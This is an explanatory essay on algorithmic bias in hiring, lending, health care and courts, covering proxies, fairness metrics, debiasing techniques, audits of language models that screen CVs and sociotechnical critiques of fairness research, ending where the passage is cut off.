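# Algorithmic bias as a social and technical problem: how organisations and individuals respond to biased information and automated decisions

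## What algorithmic bias is and how it enters a decision

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system's outputs, or the decisions people make with them, systematically and unfairly disadvantage some people. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, courts to estimate who will reoffend, employers to sort applicants, and anyone with a phone to look things up. Philosophers of technology were already arguing in the 1970s that machines are not neutral tools, but the wider public learned of the subject only in the late 2010s, through reports of specific failures. ProPublica reported in 2016 that a risk score used in American courts was biased against Black defendants. Reports followed in 2018 that an Amazon recruiting tool penalised women and that the accuracy of face-recognition products varied with sex and skin tone. Birhane (2026) recounts this history in *Algorithmic Bias*, an entry in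 the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and observes that people now use the term for problems at any stage of a system's life, although most studies look only at the model. The term "automated decision" is also broad, and includes decisions that a person makes using a software score.

### Error and unfairness

In statistics, bias is systematic error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased in this sense, though it treats no one unfairly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) define bias more broadly as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral or legal. They cite figures showing that women make up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both percentages deviate from women's share of the population. Whether either deviation is wrong depends on a moral standard and on how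 the gap arose, which the percentages do not show.

A system can be biased in one of the two senses but not the other. A developer might deliberately make a model for allocating health care statistically biased by training it on data that describe the population as it ought to be. Conversely, an accurate forecast can do harm. In 2018 the Austrian public employment service announced a system to predict each job-seeker's chances on the labour market and sort people into three groups. According to *Bias does not equal bias*, an analysis of that system, the entry "female" lowered a person's score. If employers do hire women less readily, the lower score may be correct as a prediction. But the plan gave people with the poorest predicted chances less than full access to the service's support, so correctly predicting their disadvantage would have increased it.

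Stinson (2025) argues in *Conceptual Issues in Algorithmic Bias* that statistical bias can produce morally significant bias. A statistical error becomes a moral problem when it falls mostly on one group and harms its members.

Many later typologies build on Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They call a system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly, denying people a good or giving them a bad outcome "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". By this definition, a program that fails at random is not biased, and neither is one that consistently refuses loans to people who will not repay, unless its grounds for refusing are unreasonable or inappropriate. *Bias does not equal bias* makes the fair objection that Friedman and Nissenbaum never say precisely what makes a ground unreasonable. Much of the later argument is about how to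 answer that question.

They also sort biases by where they come from:

- **Pre-existing bias** has its roots in institutions and attitudes that are older than the software. Their example is educational software that appeals more to boys than to girls, because the wider society's assumptions about gender went into its making.
- **Technical bias** comes from the constraints of the tool. A program that matches organ donors with patients has to list the candidates somehow, and the people on the first screen get an advantage over the people on later ones.
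- **Emergent bias** appears in use. A medical expert system for AIDS patients with no means of taking in new discoveries serves some of them worse as medicine moves on.

A programmer could probably fix the organ list. No test of the AIDS system on the day of its release would have measured the harm, because no harm had occurred yet.

### One application, from the first meeting to the rejection

In an invented case, Nadia is 52, lives on the far side of a city and applies for a job in an insurer's call centre. Staff there leave quickly, so the insurer (the deployer) has bought a scoring tool from a software company (the vendor).

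Long before Nadia applies, managers at the call centre have to define a good worker. They could mean someone who handles many calls, someone customers like, or someone who stays. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, that reasonable people will disagree over such definitions and that each one can affect protected groups differently. The managers choose staying because replacing people is expensive, and none of them thinks of this as a decision about age or race.

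The personnel department then hands over five years of files, which describe only the people the firm hired. If its recruiters used to pass over older applicants, the files contain few of them, and the qualities that distinguish a good older worker may differ from those that distinguish a good younger one. Barocas and Selbst warn that software will tend to pick up the more common pattern. Careful sampling does not fully solve this problem. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that a group which makes up 5% of the population will make up 5% of a perfectly representative sample, which may be too few people for a reliable model.

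Next, an analyst at the vendor picks the label, the outcome that the model will predict. The obvious choice is "left within twelve months". The file usually doesn't record why a worker left, so someone pushed out by a hostile supervisor gets the same label as someone who got bored. In *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field, Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) collect evidence that stereotypes can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. They note that evaluations can end in dismissal, which shortens the tenure that hiring software predicts.

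Collecting more data does not correct bias that comes from skewed labels. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles, and who fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague whose model scores female job candidates poorly also collects more records of women, but the model does not improve because its labels are human ratings, and the new ratings are as skewed as the old ones.

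The vendor's engineers train the model. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and usually every mistake counts the same. If one worker in twenty is over fifty, the model can do well on average while doing badly on all the workers over fifty. The engineers also choose which facts about a person the model uses, and they have included the distance from home to work.

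The model gives Nadia a score of 0.46, an estimated 46% chance of leaving within the year. Someone must then choose the score above which applicants are not interviewed. The head of recruitment chooses 0.40, only because the team has time for a limited number of interviews. This excludes Nadia, who would have been interviewed if the cutoff had been 0.50.

The recruiter never sees 0.46, only a red mark and the words "high risk". Danks and London describe a mismatch between what an output means and what its reader needs it to mean. Here the output means "resembles people who left", but the recruiter reads it as "unreliable". The recruiter is allowed to overrule the mark. This is a form of human oversight, in which a person can review or change an output before it takes effect. Its value depends on whether recruiters use it.

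Nadia gets a two-line email that does not mention a score. She is about to move to a flat ten minutes from the call centre, which would have changed the result, but she has no reason to bring it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry gives this as one ground for a right to an explanation, since people cannot correct errors in factors they do not know about. Nadia can appeal only if the insurer has set up a procedure or the law requires one. The insurer will never find out whether she would have stayed, so next year's files will not show whether rejecting her was a mistake.

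### Why deleting the attribute does not remove it

Nadia belongs to an ethnic minority, and the vendor removed ethnicity from the data at the start. Ethnicity, like race, sex, age or disability, is a protected attribute, which means the law forbids discrimination based on it. Deleting it changes less than one would hope, because where ethnic groups live in different districts, the distance from home to work carries some of the same information. Distance is then a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for something else.

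*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) explains why proxies for race and sex are hard to eliminate. If race or sex helps to predict the outcome, the software will learn to use other traits that correlate with it, such as a postcode or a degree from the women's college Wellesley. If developers forbid those traits, it will learn to use others that work slightly less well. This happens without ill will, because the software has only a prediction task and a set of correlated facts.

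Barocas and Selbst describe a real case of the commuting example. A company called Evolv found that distance from work was among the best predictors of staff turnover, but stopped using it because of residential segregation. Other companies went on using it. Its appeal is understandable, since people with longer journeys are presumably more likely to get tired of them. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious way to determine how strong a correlation with a protected group has to be before it is worrying.

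Scholars disagree about what counts as a proxy. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, two legal scholars whom Hellman discusses, propose that a trait is a proxy when it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. Under this definition, a life insurer uses a proxy if its model includes membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Postcodes in lending do not qualify, because they also track income and wealth and so predict repayment even among people of the same race. A second account defines a proxy as a trait whose correlation with the protected attribute is explained by past injustice, which includes postcodes but not the Facebook group. A third, which Hellman finds in a 1979 US Supreme Court decision, depends on what the decision-maker intended. Hellman concludes that nobody can choose among these accounts without first saying what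 discrimination is and why the law protects the attribute. An engineer therefore cannot simply carry out an instruction to "remove all proxies".

### Counting by group

Measuring how a tool treats two groups requires knowing what happened to the people it scored. Suppose the insurer once hired 300 people without looking at their scores, and a year later compared the tool's predictions with what had happened. "Flagged" means the tool predicted that a person would leave early.

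| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and left | 24 | 30 |
| Flagged, but stayed | 16 | 20 |
| Not flagged, but left | 16 | 10 |
| Not flagged, and stayed | 144 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

The **selection rate** is the share of a group that receives a given outcome. Here the tool flagged 40 of 200 people in group A (20%) and 50 of 100 in group B (50%). The remaining 80% of group A and 50% of group B would have gone on to an interview. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. Group B's interview rate is 62.5% of group A's. Programmers have turned the rule into a metric and named it "disparate impact", after the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Watkins and Chen (2024) examine the confusion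 this shared name causes, since the ratio alone cannot show whether a practice was justified.

**Precision** is the share of flagged people who were rightly flagged. It was 60% in both groups (24 of 40 people in group A and 30 of 50 in group B), so a flag was equally likely to be correct in either.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people without the predicted outcome, in this case those who stayed, whom the tool wrongly flagged. In group A that is 16 of 160, or 10%. In group B it is 20 of 60, or 33%. (Dividing the same 20 people by the 50 flagged gives 40%, which is 100% minus the precision.) So a worker who stayed was more than three times as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A. The vendor can correctly quote the precision, and a rejected applicant can correctly quote the false positive rate. This sort of conflict is mathematically very hard to avoid when the groups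 differ in the share of people who leave.

### Biased decisions and biased information

The insurer's tool helps to allocate jobs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes algorithms like this, which allocate benefits and burdens, from those that provide information, such as search engines. Suresh and Guttag draw a similar distinction, taken from earlier work, between allocative harms, which withhold opportunities or resources from a group, and representational harms, which diminish a group's identity. Safiya Noble found that searches for "Black girls" returned largely pornography. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely than searches for white-sounding ones to return a result related to an arrest record.

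It is often unclear what unbiased information would look like. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. Image results for the search "CEO" could match that figure, which would help keep it there, or show a different share of women, which would misrepresent the present. Google chose to show more women.

Language models can also treat dialect as a proxy for race when they generate text. Birhane's encyclopedia entry cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models made old racist associations with African Americans based on dialect alone. Training on human feedback made this worse by hiding the overt prejudice while leaving the covert prejudice in place.

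Information also influences decisions, even when the system that supplies it does not make them. Barocas and Selbst mention an employer who searches for a candidate's name, sees an advertisement suggesting a criminal record, and rejects the candidate.

### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

Writers on bias often use the term "sociotechnical system" for a hiring tool together with the people, rules and organisations that make it work and give its scores effect. The term comes from research on coal mining, which Trist (1981) describes at first hand in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*. In 1949 researchers at the Tavistock Institute in London were studying why productivity in Britain's newly nationalised pits was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Absenteeism averaged 20%. Ken Bamforth, a former miner on the staff, returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that miners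 on a new seam, the Haighmoor, worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Their absenteeism was low and their output high. Elsewhere in the same pit, where each man had one task and was closely supervised, the usual problems continued.

Trist's account is limited because he helped found the approach he describes and draws on only one seam. But the work there led to a lasting idea, that machinery does not dictate how people must organise around it and that results depend on how well the two fit. In 1950 Trist proposed treating work organisations as sociotechnical systems. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) follows the approach into the introduction of computer systems. Science and technology studies, a field that examines science and engineering as human activities, later added that people produce data rather than finding them ready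 to collect. By 2019 Andrew Selbst and four co-authors were applying the term "sociotechnical" to fairness research itself, in a paper on the errors that follow when designers leave out the social setting.

Researchers disagree about how much of such a system has to change to correct bias. Some hold that bias is a fault in the data or the model, which engineers can measure and correct. Others reply that only the whole process, including its managers, recruiters and appeals, can be fair or unfair. A more radical group focuses on the society that produced the records and concludes that some of these systems should not exist.

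## The view that bias is a measurable fault that can be corrected

People who see bias as a correctable fault argue that a biased model is easier to detect and repair than a biased recruiter, though they rarely think that software is neutral. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that when an algorithm is involved, "proving discrimination will be easier – or at least it should be".

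### What an investigator can do with a model

They first argue that asking people whether they discriminated reveals little. A manager accused of passing over women may lie, or may not know whether the accusation is true, because people make many choices automatically and come up with reasons afterwards. One eye-tracking study they cite found that hiring staff spend about six seconds on a CV.

Reading a model's code reveals little about how it will behave. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that the only way to find out is to run the model, but this is easy to do. An investigator can change a single entry in one applicant's file, run the model again and compare the two scores, then repeat this for every applicant on record. An investigator can't run the same test on a hiring manager, who would remember the first interview.

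An investigator can also work out where a gap came from, because the builders had to write their choices down. A police force that trains its hiring model on arrest numbers will favour applicants likely to make arrests, and may reject those who would get on well with residents. A firm that records which high school people attended, but not how they did there, will overlook strong pupils from poor schools, and in a segregated school system many of those pupils belong to minorities. The investigator can change one such choice, retrain the model and see how much of the gap closes. An outsider with the firm's data can also check whether the firm settled for a needlessly bad model that happened to hurt one group. Any remaining gap comes from outside the model, for instance from unequal schooling.

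All this depends on records, so Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to make firms store their training data and other model components. They warn that without such rules discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. They want "safeguards against the biases of the people who built" the algorithms, rather than against algorithms as such. They also expect disadvantaged groups to benefit from greater accuracy alone. In an analysis of bail decisions in New York, better predictions of risk would in principle have let judges jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, and nine in ten of the city's jail inmates were Black or Hispanic. The 42% figure is a projection from past cases, and no court had tested the approach.

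In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Sendhil Mullainathan (2019) compares two studies he worked on, one of human bias and one of algorithmic bias. In the first, a 2004 study, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job adverts with fictitious CVs and found that a White-sounding name raised callbacks by 50%. The work took months of faxing applications and setting up voicemail numbers, and the result did not show that any particular firm was at fault. Finding bias in a health-care algorithm, by contrast, was a statistical exercise on existing data. The algorithm's bias was also easier to correct. The research team soon had a prototype of a corrected version, whereas training people about implicit bias has had a modest effect at best.

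I would be a fairer contest if outsiders could usually get at the algorithm.

The researchers who studied the health-care product had access to its inputs, outputs and training objective, which firms rarely share. Mullainathan is therefore contrasting a product whose workings researchers could examine with employers they could observe only from outside.

Logg (2019) argues in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* that when firms find a tool is biased, they tend to scrap it and go back to human judgement, which produced the bias in the first place. Logg calls this "as counterproductive as blaming a mirror for reflecting a bruise on your forehead". The example is Amazon's recruiting tool. Amazon used 500 models to find which cues predicted success, which it defined as being hired at the company. Verbs such as "executed" and "captured" predicted hiring, and most of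 the applicants who used them were men. Logg infers that this language had swayed managers, probably without their noticing, and suggests that a firm could black out such words before recruiters read a CV. In *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, published in Communications of the ACM, Mullainathan likewise holds that a biased output should make people worry even more about the human decisions.

Kleinberg and colleagues explain a limit of this diagnosis. When several traits are correlated, training selects whichever ones predict best, so a trait's presence in the model does not show that it caused anything. Amazon's managers may have cared about the word "executed", or they may have preferred men, who happened to write it. A firm can use the model to decide where to look, but it still has to find out why a trait was predictive.

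### Three places to make the correction

Engineers can intervene before, during or after training. In the earlier example of the insurer's call centre, the tool had wrongly flagged 10% of the workers who stayed in group A and 33% of those who stayed in group B.

Before training, engineers can reweight the records. To get the weight for each combination of group and outcome, they divide the number of records expected if leaving were unrelated to group by the actual number. Overall, 80 of the 300 workers left, so at that rate group B's 100 workers would include 100 × 80/300 = 26.7 leavers. The group has 40, so each of those leavers' records gets a weight of 26.7/40 = 0.67.

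| | Records | Expected if leaving were unrelated to group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, left | 40 | 53.3 | 1.33 |
| Group A, stayed | 160 | 146.7 | 0.92 |
| Group B, left | 40 | 26.7 | 0.67 |
| Group B, stayed | 60 | 73.3 | 1.22 |

A mistake about someone in group B who stayed now counts as 1.22 mistakes, and in the weighted data both groups leave at the same rate. This reweighting makes sense if the original difference was an artefact, for example of one hostile supervisor who has since gone. If group B will keep leaving more often, the new model will underestimate how often, and nobody can tell from the file which is true. Correcting bias in stored records also doesn't guarantee that the model will be unbiased in use. The city of Amsterdam reweighted the data for a welfare-fraud model, and bias came back in a live trial.

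During training, engineers can change what counts as a good model. A fairness constraint adds a penalty to the usual error rate, so that training minimises

error rate + λ × (gap in false positive rates),

where λ is a number the engineers choose. The existing tool made 62 mistakes about 300 people, an error rate of 20.7%, with a gap of 23.3 points. Suppose another model makes 68 mistakes (22.7%) with a gap of 5 points. If λ is zero, the existing tool wins. If λ is 0.2, it scores 0.207 + 0.047 = 0.253, the alternative scores 0.227 + 0.010 = 0.237, and training prefers the alternative. The choice of λ settles how many extra mistakes the insurer will accept for a smaller gap, which is a decision for managers even when an engineer types in the number.

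After training, engineers can change the cutoffs without changing the model. Suppose the insurer raises the cutoff for group B from 0.40 to 0.55, and 26 people score between the two, 14 who stayed and 12 who left. The tool now wrongly flags 6 of the 60 stayers in group B, or 10%, the same as in group A. If Nadia belongs to group B, her score of 0.46 now gets her an interview. But flags used to be right 60% of the time in both groups, and they are now right 75% of the time in group B and still 60% in group A. The insurer also has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and American law forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race on employment tests.

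### Many equally good models

A firm may be able to correct bias without giving up any accuracy. The insurer's tool made 30 mistakes about group B, wrongly flagging 20 people who stayed and missing 10 who left. A different model could also make 30 mistakes, but wrongly flag 12 and miss 18. It would send 66% of group B to interview instead of 50%, raising group B's interview rate from 62.5% of group A's to 82.5%, enough to pass the four-fifths rule.

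Many models can be equally accurate overall and still differ in which people they misjudge, which researchers call model multiplicity. Such models are easy to produce because training involves chance, for example in which records engineers hold back for testing and in what order the software reads the rest. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that finding the least discriminatory model is difficult, but that with some effort a firm can "almost certainly" find one less discriminatory than its first. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) connects the idea to American law, under which a plaintiff can answer a firm's justification by pointing to an alternative that would serve the firm equally well with less disparate impact.

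Sceptics in the finance industry object that the search for a less discriminatory model need never end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The firm should stop when the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is worth less to it than the cost of training that model. If a model costs $1,000 to train and the firm values a one-point reduction at $50,000, it stops when the expected reduction drops below 0.02 of a point. The firm cannot know the expected reduction, so the procedure uses the models already trained to calculate an upper limit that very probably exceeds it. The firm could show the result to a court.

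On credit and housing data, the gains from retraining ran out quickly. After about 60 models, each new one brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. This makes the search practical and leaves less excuse for not trying it. Any disparity that remains after 60 attempts will need a different remedy, such as other data or other inputs. Retraining also cannot correct a label that measures the wrong thing.

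### The health-risk score

Mullainathan was thinking of correcting a bad label. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find these patients. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of them using a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

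The software did not use race. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated how places on the programme would change if healthier White patients just above the cutoff were swapped for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

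The bias arose because the software predicted spending, which its builders had used as a proxy for the need for care. Its predictions of cost showed little racial bias. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the software underestimated Black patients' need relative to that of White patients. All the patients had insurance, and the researchers point to other reasons for the gap in spending, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic, and distrust and discrimination between doctors and patients.

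They then trained three models that differed only in the label, again leaving out race, and looked at the patients each one placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

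Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, with a modest loss of accuracy in predicting cost, but the share remained well below the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually turned out to have, which no forecast can fully anticipate, so its figure is better evidence of the size of the problem than of what a new label can achieve. Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had drawn them at random from patients with similar scores.

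The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label combining health with cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". The reduction was in predictions on stored data, and the paper has no count of patients who later received more care. By December 2019 the team was offering health systems free help to build a corrected tool, and Mullainathan reported that many had accepted.

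*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that extra information can make a model worse when the label is flawed. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives where police patrol heavily, that person probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. A model that predicts arrests will nonetheless rate that person as riskier once it includes the neighbourhood. Leaving the neighbourhood out makes the model worse at predicting arrests but can make it better at predicting crime. Researchers seldom have data on the true outcome, so the decision about what to include often rests on assumptions they cannot check. Obermeyer and colleagues could check theirs because they had medical records to compare with the bills. Where such records exist, the check does not need a large sample.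 *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that identified the less biased label in the same kind of data from 1,024 patients.

### Language models that read CVs

Employers can now ask general-purpose language models to judge applicants, and researchers can test them much as Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

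GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. This gap is somewhat larger than the 1.6 points a field experiment found among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for running many tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

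Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later rounds of training first overcorrected the bias and then moved towards neutrality. Their evidence is thin, since it includes only one model from 2023, and some recent models still have clear gaps. The audit does show that bias can change direction from one release to the next. This supports the claim that software is easier to change than people, but it also means that an employer can no longer rely on its test results once the vendor updates the model.

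*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit published three months later, found contrary evidence. It tested six models that anyone can download and varied the wording of the job advert. Adverts that stressed assertive, "agentic" qualities lowered the scores of female candidates. The effect was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every comparison goes the same way. Adverts with coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-White candidates, with a much larger effect of 0.65 to 0.76.

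The two audits are less contradictory than they look because they used different models and methods. Gao and colleagues signalled race through names, whereas the later audit stated the candidate's group outright and traced most of the effect to that label. The direction of bias seems to depend on the advert, the form of the question and how the prompt indicates the candidate's group. Employers therefore cannot rely on a published result about a model in general and would have to test their own adverts and prompts.

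Neither audit checked whether the models pick good workers. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) measured both accuracy and bias in several general language models and one model built for hiring. It judged the general models decent at classifying CVs. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried two fixes that change the prompt, which are the easiest kind to apply, though anti-bias instructions have failed in more realistic tests.

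### Who measures, and with what data

Holders of this view concede that bias goes uncorrected if nobody looks for it. Mullainathan wrote that algorithms could reduce discrimination with "proper regulation", which the United States lacked. He argued that this would require a well-funded agency with trained auditors, and that the deeper biases of American society would remain even then. Without such regulation, many organisations check whether a model works but don't check it for bias. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that 61% of American hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals with less money and expertise were less likely to do so. By 2024, according to the US health department's technology office, ASTP (2025), most hospitals with predictive AI evaluated for bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models.

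Measuring bias also requires data on the attributes that firms tend to delete. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for Black pupils. Only a model that includes race can detect that these pupils do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* supports this with medical data. A model without race underestimated the risks of Black participants, who made up 66.1% of the people it placed in the higher-risk half. Including race raised that share to 74.4% and made the predictions better calibrated. The insurer's vendor had deleted ethnicity, so it could not have produced the table that revealed the gap.

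## The view that fairness belongs to the whole decision process

Reweighting, fairness constraints and new cutoffs all change a model's outputs, and engineers judge their success by measuring those outputs again. But whether an applicant gets an interview also depends on the recruiter, the manager's targets and the rules on appeals. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that a technical tool is only one part of such a system. They therefore consider it a category error to ask whether the tool alone is fair. They call this an "abstraction error" because it comes from abstraction, the computer science practice of treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it.

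Two of these five critics, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had themselves helped write the 2015 paper that turned the four-fifths rule into a fairness metric.

### Three sizes of box

The narrowest view of a system includes only the model, and Selbst and colleagues call this the algorithmic frame. Engineers working in this frame take the recorded facts and the label as given and ask how well the model predicts the label. They would judge the insurer's tool good if it predicts who will leave the call centre within twelve months. Nobody can define fairness within this frame, because nothing in it distinguishes a good label from a bad one or one group from another.

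The data frame also includes the tool's inputs and outputs, so engineers can ask whether "left within twelve months" was a sensible label, and whether the tool wrongly flags more of one group's stayers than another's. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that turn an output into a decision, such as the insurer's recruiter who reads the red mark and the head of recruitment who chose the cutoff.

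What counts as the result depends on how much of the decision process the analysis includes. Selbst and colleagues use the example of risk scores that American judges see when deciding what happens to defendants before trial. In the data frame, the result is an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. In the sociotechnical frame, it is the judge's order to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Since the order is what affects the defendant, a guarantee of fairness has to cover it.

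### A guarantee that officials can undo

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that people can fall into when they define the system too narrowly. One, the framing trap, is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. For example, a vendor might promise that a court using its cutoffs will have a racial disparity of no more than some percentage. The promise depends on judges following the tool. If they follow it only some of the time, the real disparity may be larger, and if they depart from it more often for one group, the promise may be worthless.

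Suppose a benefits office uses a model to choose which claimants to investigate for fraud, and officials can cancel the model's flags or add their own.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the model | 30 | 30 |
| Flags that officials cancelled | 10 | 3 |
| Flags that officials added | 2 | 7 |
| Finally investigated | 22 | 34 |

The model treated the groups equally by this measure, but the office investigates 22% of the first group and 34% of the second. A manager could easily miss this gap because officials agreed with the model in 178 of 200 cases (89%) and overruled it only slightly more often in the first group (12 times) than in the second (10 times). The gap arose because officials mostly removed flags in the first group and mostly added them in the second.

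The officials may have been right. They may have read files that the model lacked, and all ten of the people they cleared in the first group may have been honest. To find out, the office would need to know whether each claimant whose flag changed was honest. But the example does show that equal flags can still lead to unequal decisions. Officials could also correct for a model that flags the groups unequally and reach equal decisions.

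An engineer might try to include the officials' decisions in the calculation. They cancelled a third of the flags in the first group and a tenth in the second, and they added flags for 2 of the 70 unflagged people in the first group and 7 of 70 in the second. If they kept to those rates, a model that flagged 36 people in the first group and 20 in the second would lead to about 26 investigations in each. This is still a technical fix, and it would stop working if officials changed their habits, which they might do if they noticed that the model now flagged more of the first group. The office would also have to explain to claimants in that group why it had raised their chances of being flagged to make up for its own staff's decisions.

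As a remedy, Selbst and colleagues propose "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for designing the technical and human parts of a system together. A mobile phone, for example, works only if there are also network operators, regulators and somewhere to charge it. They advise designers to include at least one technical and one social element within the boundary of the system they analyse, and to state what that boundary contains so that nobody overestimates the fairness guarantee. The benefits office would have to report investigations as well as flags.

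### Reusing a tool somewhere else

The portability trap is the failure to see that a solution designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers value code they can reuse. The same method for sorting people into two classes can predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work, and one team of researchers has designed a "fair wrapper" to go around any such classifier. Yet even two courts in the same country can differ enough to cause this problem. The trap is hard to avoid because every change that makes a tool fit one court better makes it less suitable for the next.

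Selbst and colleagues take their remedy from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or meter and pay for the electricity. Akrich called the behaviour that designers expect of users a "script". Selbst and colleagues argue that developers of a supposedly fair tool should write down its intended uses and limits, and that buyers should assume it may need changes. The audits of language models that read CVs give this advice some support, since the direction of bias seemed to depend on the advert and the prompt.

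### What a formula leaves out

The formalism trap is the belief that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of fairness. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons why it cannot.

One argument for this view is that fairness partly concerns procedure. Dismissing someone because of race is illegal, while dismissing the same person for another reason may be lawful, even though the outcome is the same. The four-fifths rule, which compares the selection rates of different groups, does not assess procedure. In American law, a low ratio only begins an inquiry into whether the employer can justify the test.

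Fairness also depends on context. Judging which distinctions between people are wrong requires knowledge of the particular society. The consequences of a mistake also vary with the setting. When software screens CVs, a wrongful rejection ends a candidate's chances, whereas wrongly letting someone through means the employer holds an unnecessary interview. In a criminal court, a score that is wrongly high can keep a person in jail. When fairness measures conflict, as they often must, mathematics cannot determine which of them suits the setting.

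Finally, people are entitled to keep arguing about fairness. Legislation, court cases and campaigns change what a society regards as discrimination. A programmer who fixes one definition in code takes a side in that argument, often without any public process. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applied the five traps to several other branches of AI research and judged all of them prone to this trap. It concluded that technical practitioners need to be able to challenge proposed standards in public.

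Selbst and colleagues turn for a remedy to the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker, who studied how new technologies settle into a standard form. At first, different groups want different things from the technology. The debate ends when the relevant groups regard the problem as solved, sometimes because they have redefined it to suit an existing solution. Selbst and colleagues fear that developers will settle the question of fairness in this way, by agreeing that any model containing a fairness formula is fair. They want designers to delay agreement until the people the system judges have had a say. For risk scores, they suggest models that people can interpret and a formal opportunity for defence lawyers to challenge a score before the judge.

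This remedy is hard to carry out in full, because a court has to adopt a definition of fairness by the time it starts using the tool. A procedure for revising that definition is probably the most anyone can ask for.

### What changes when the tool arrives

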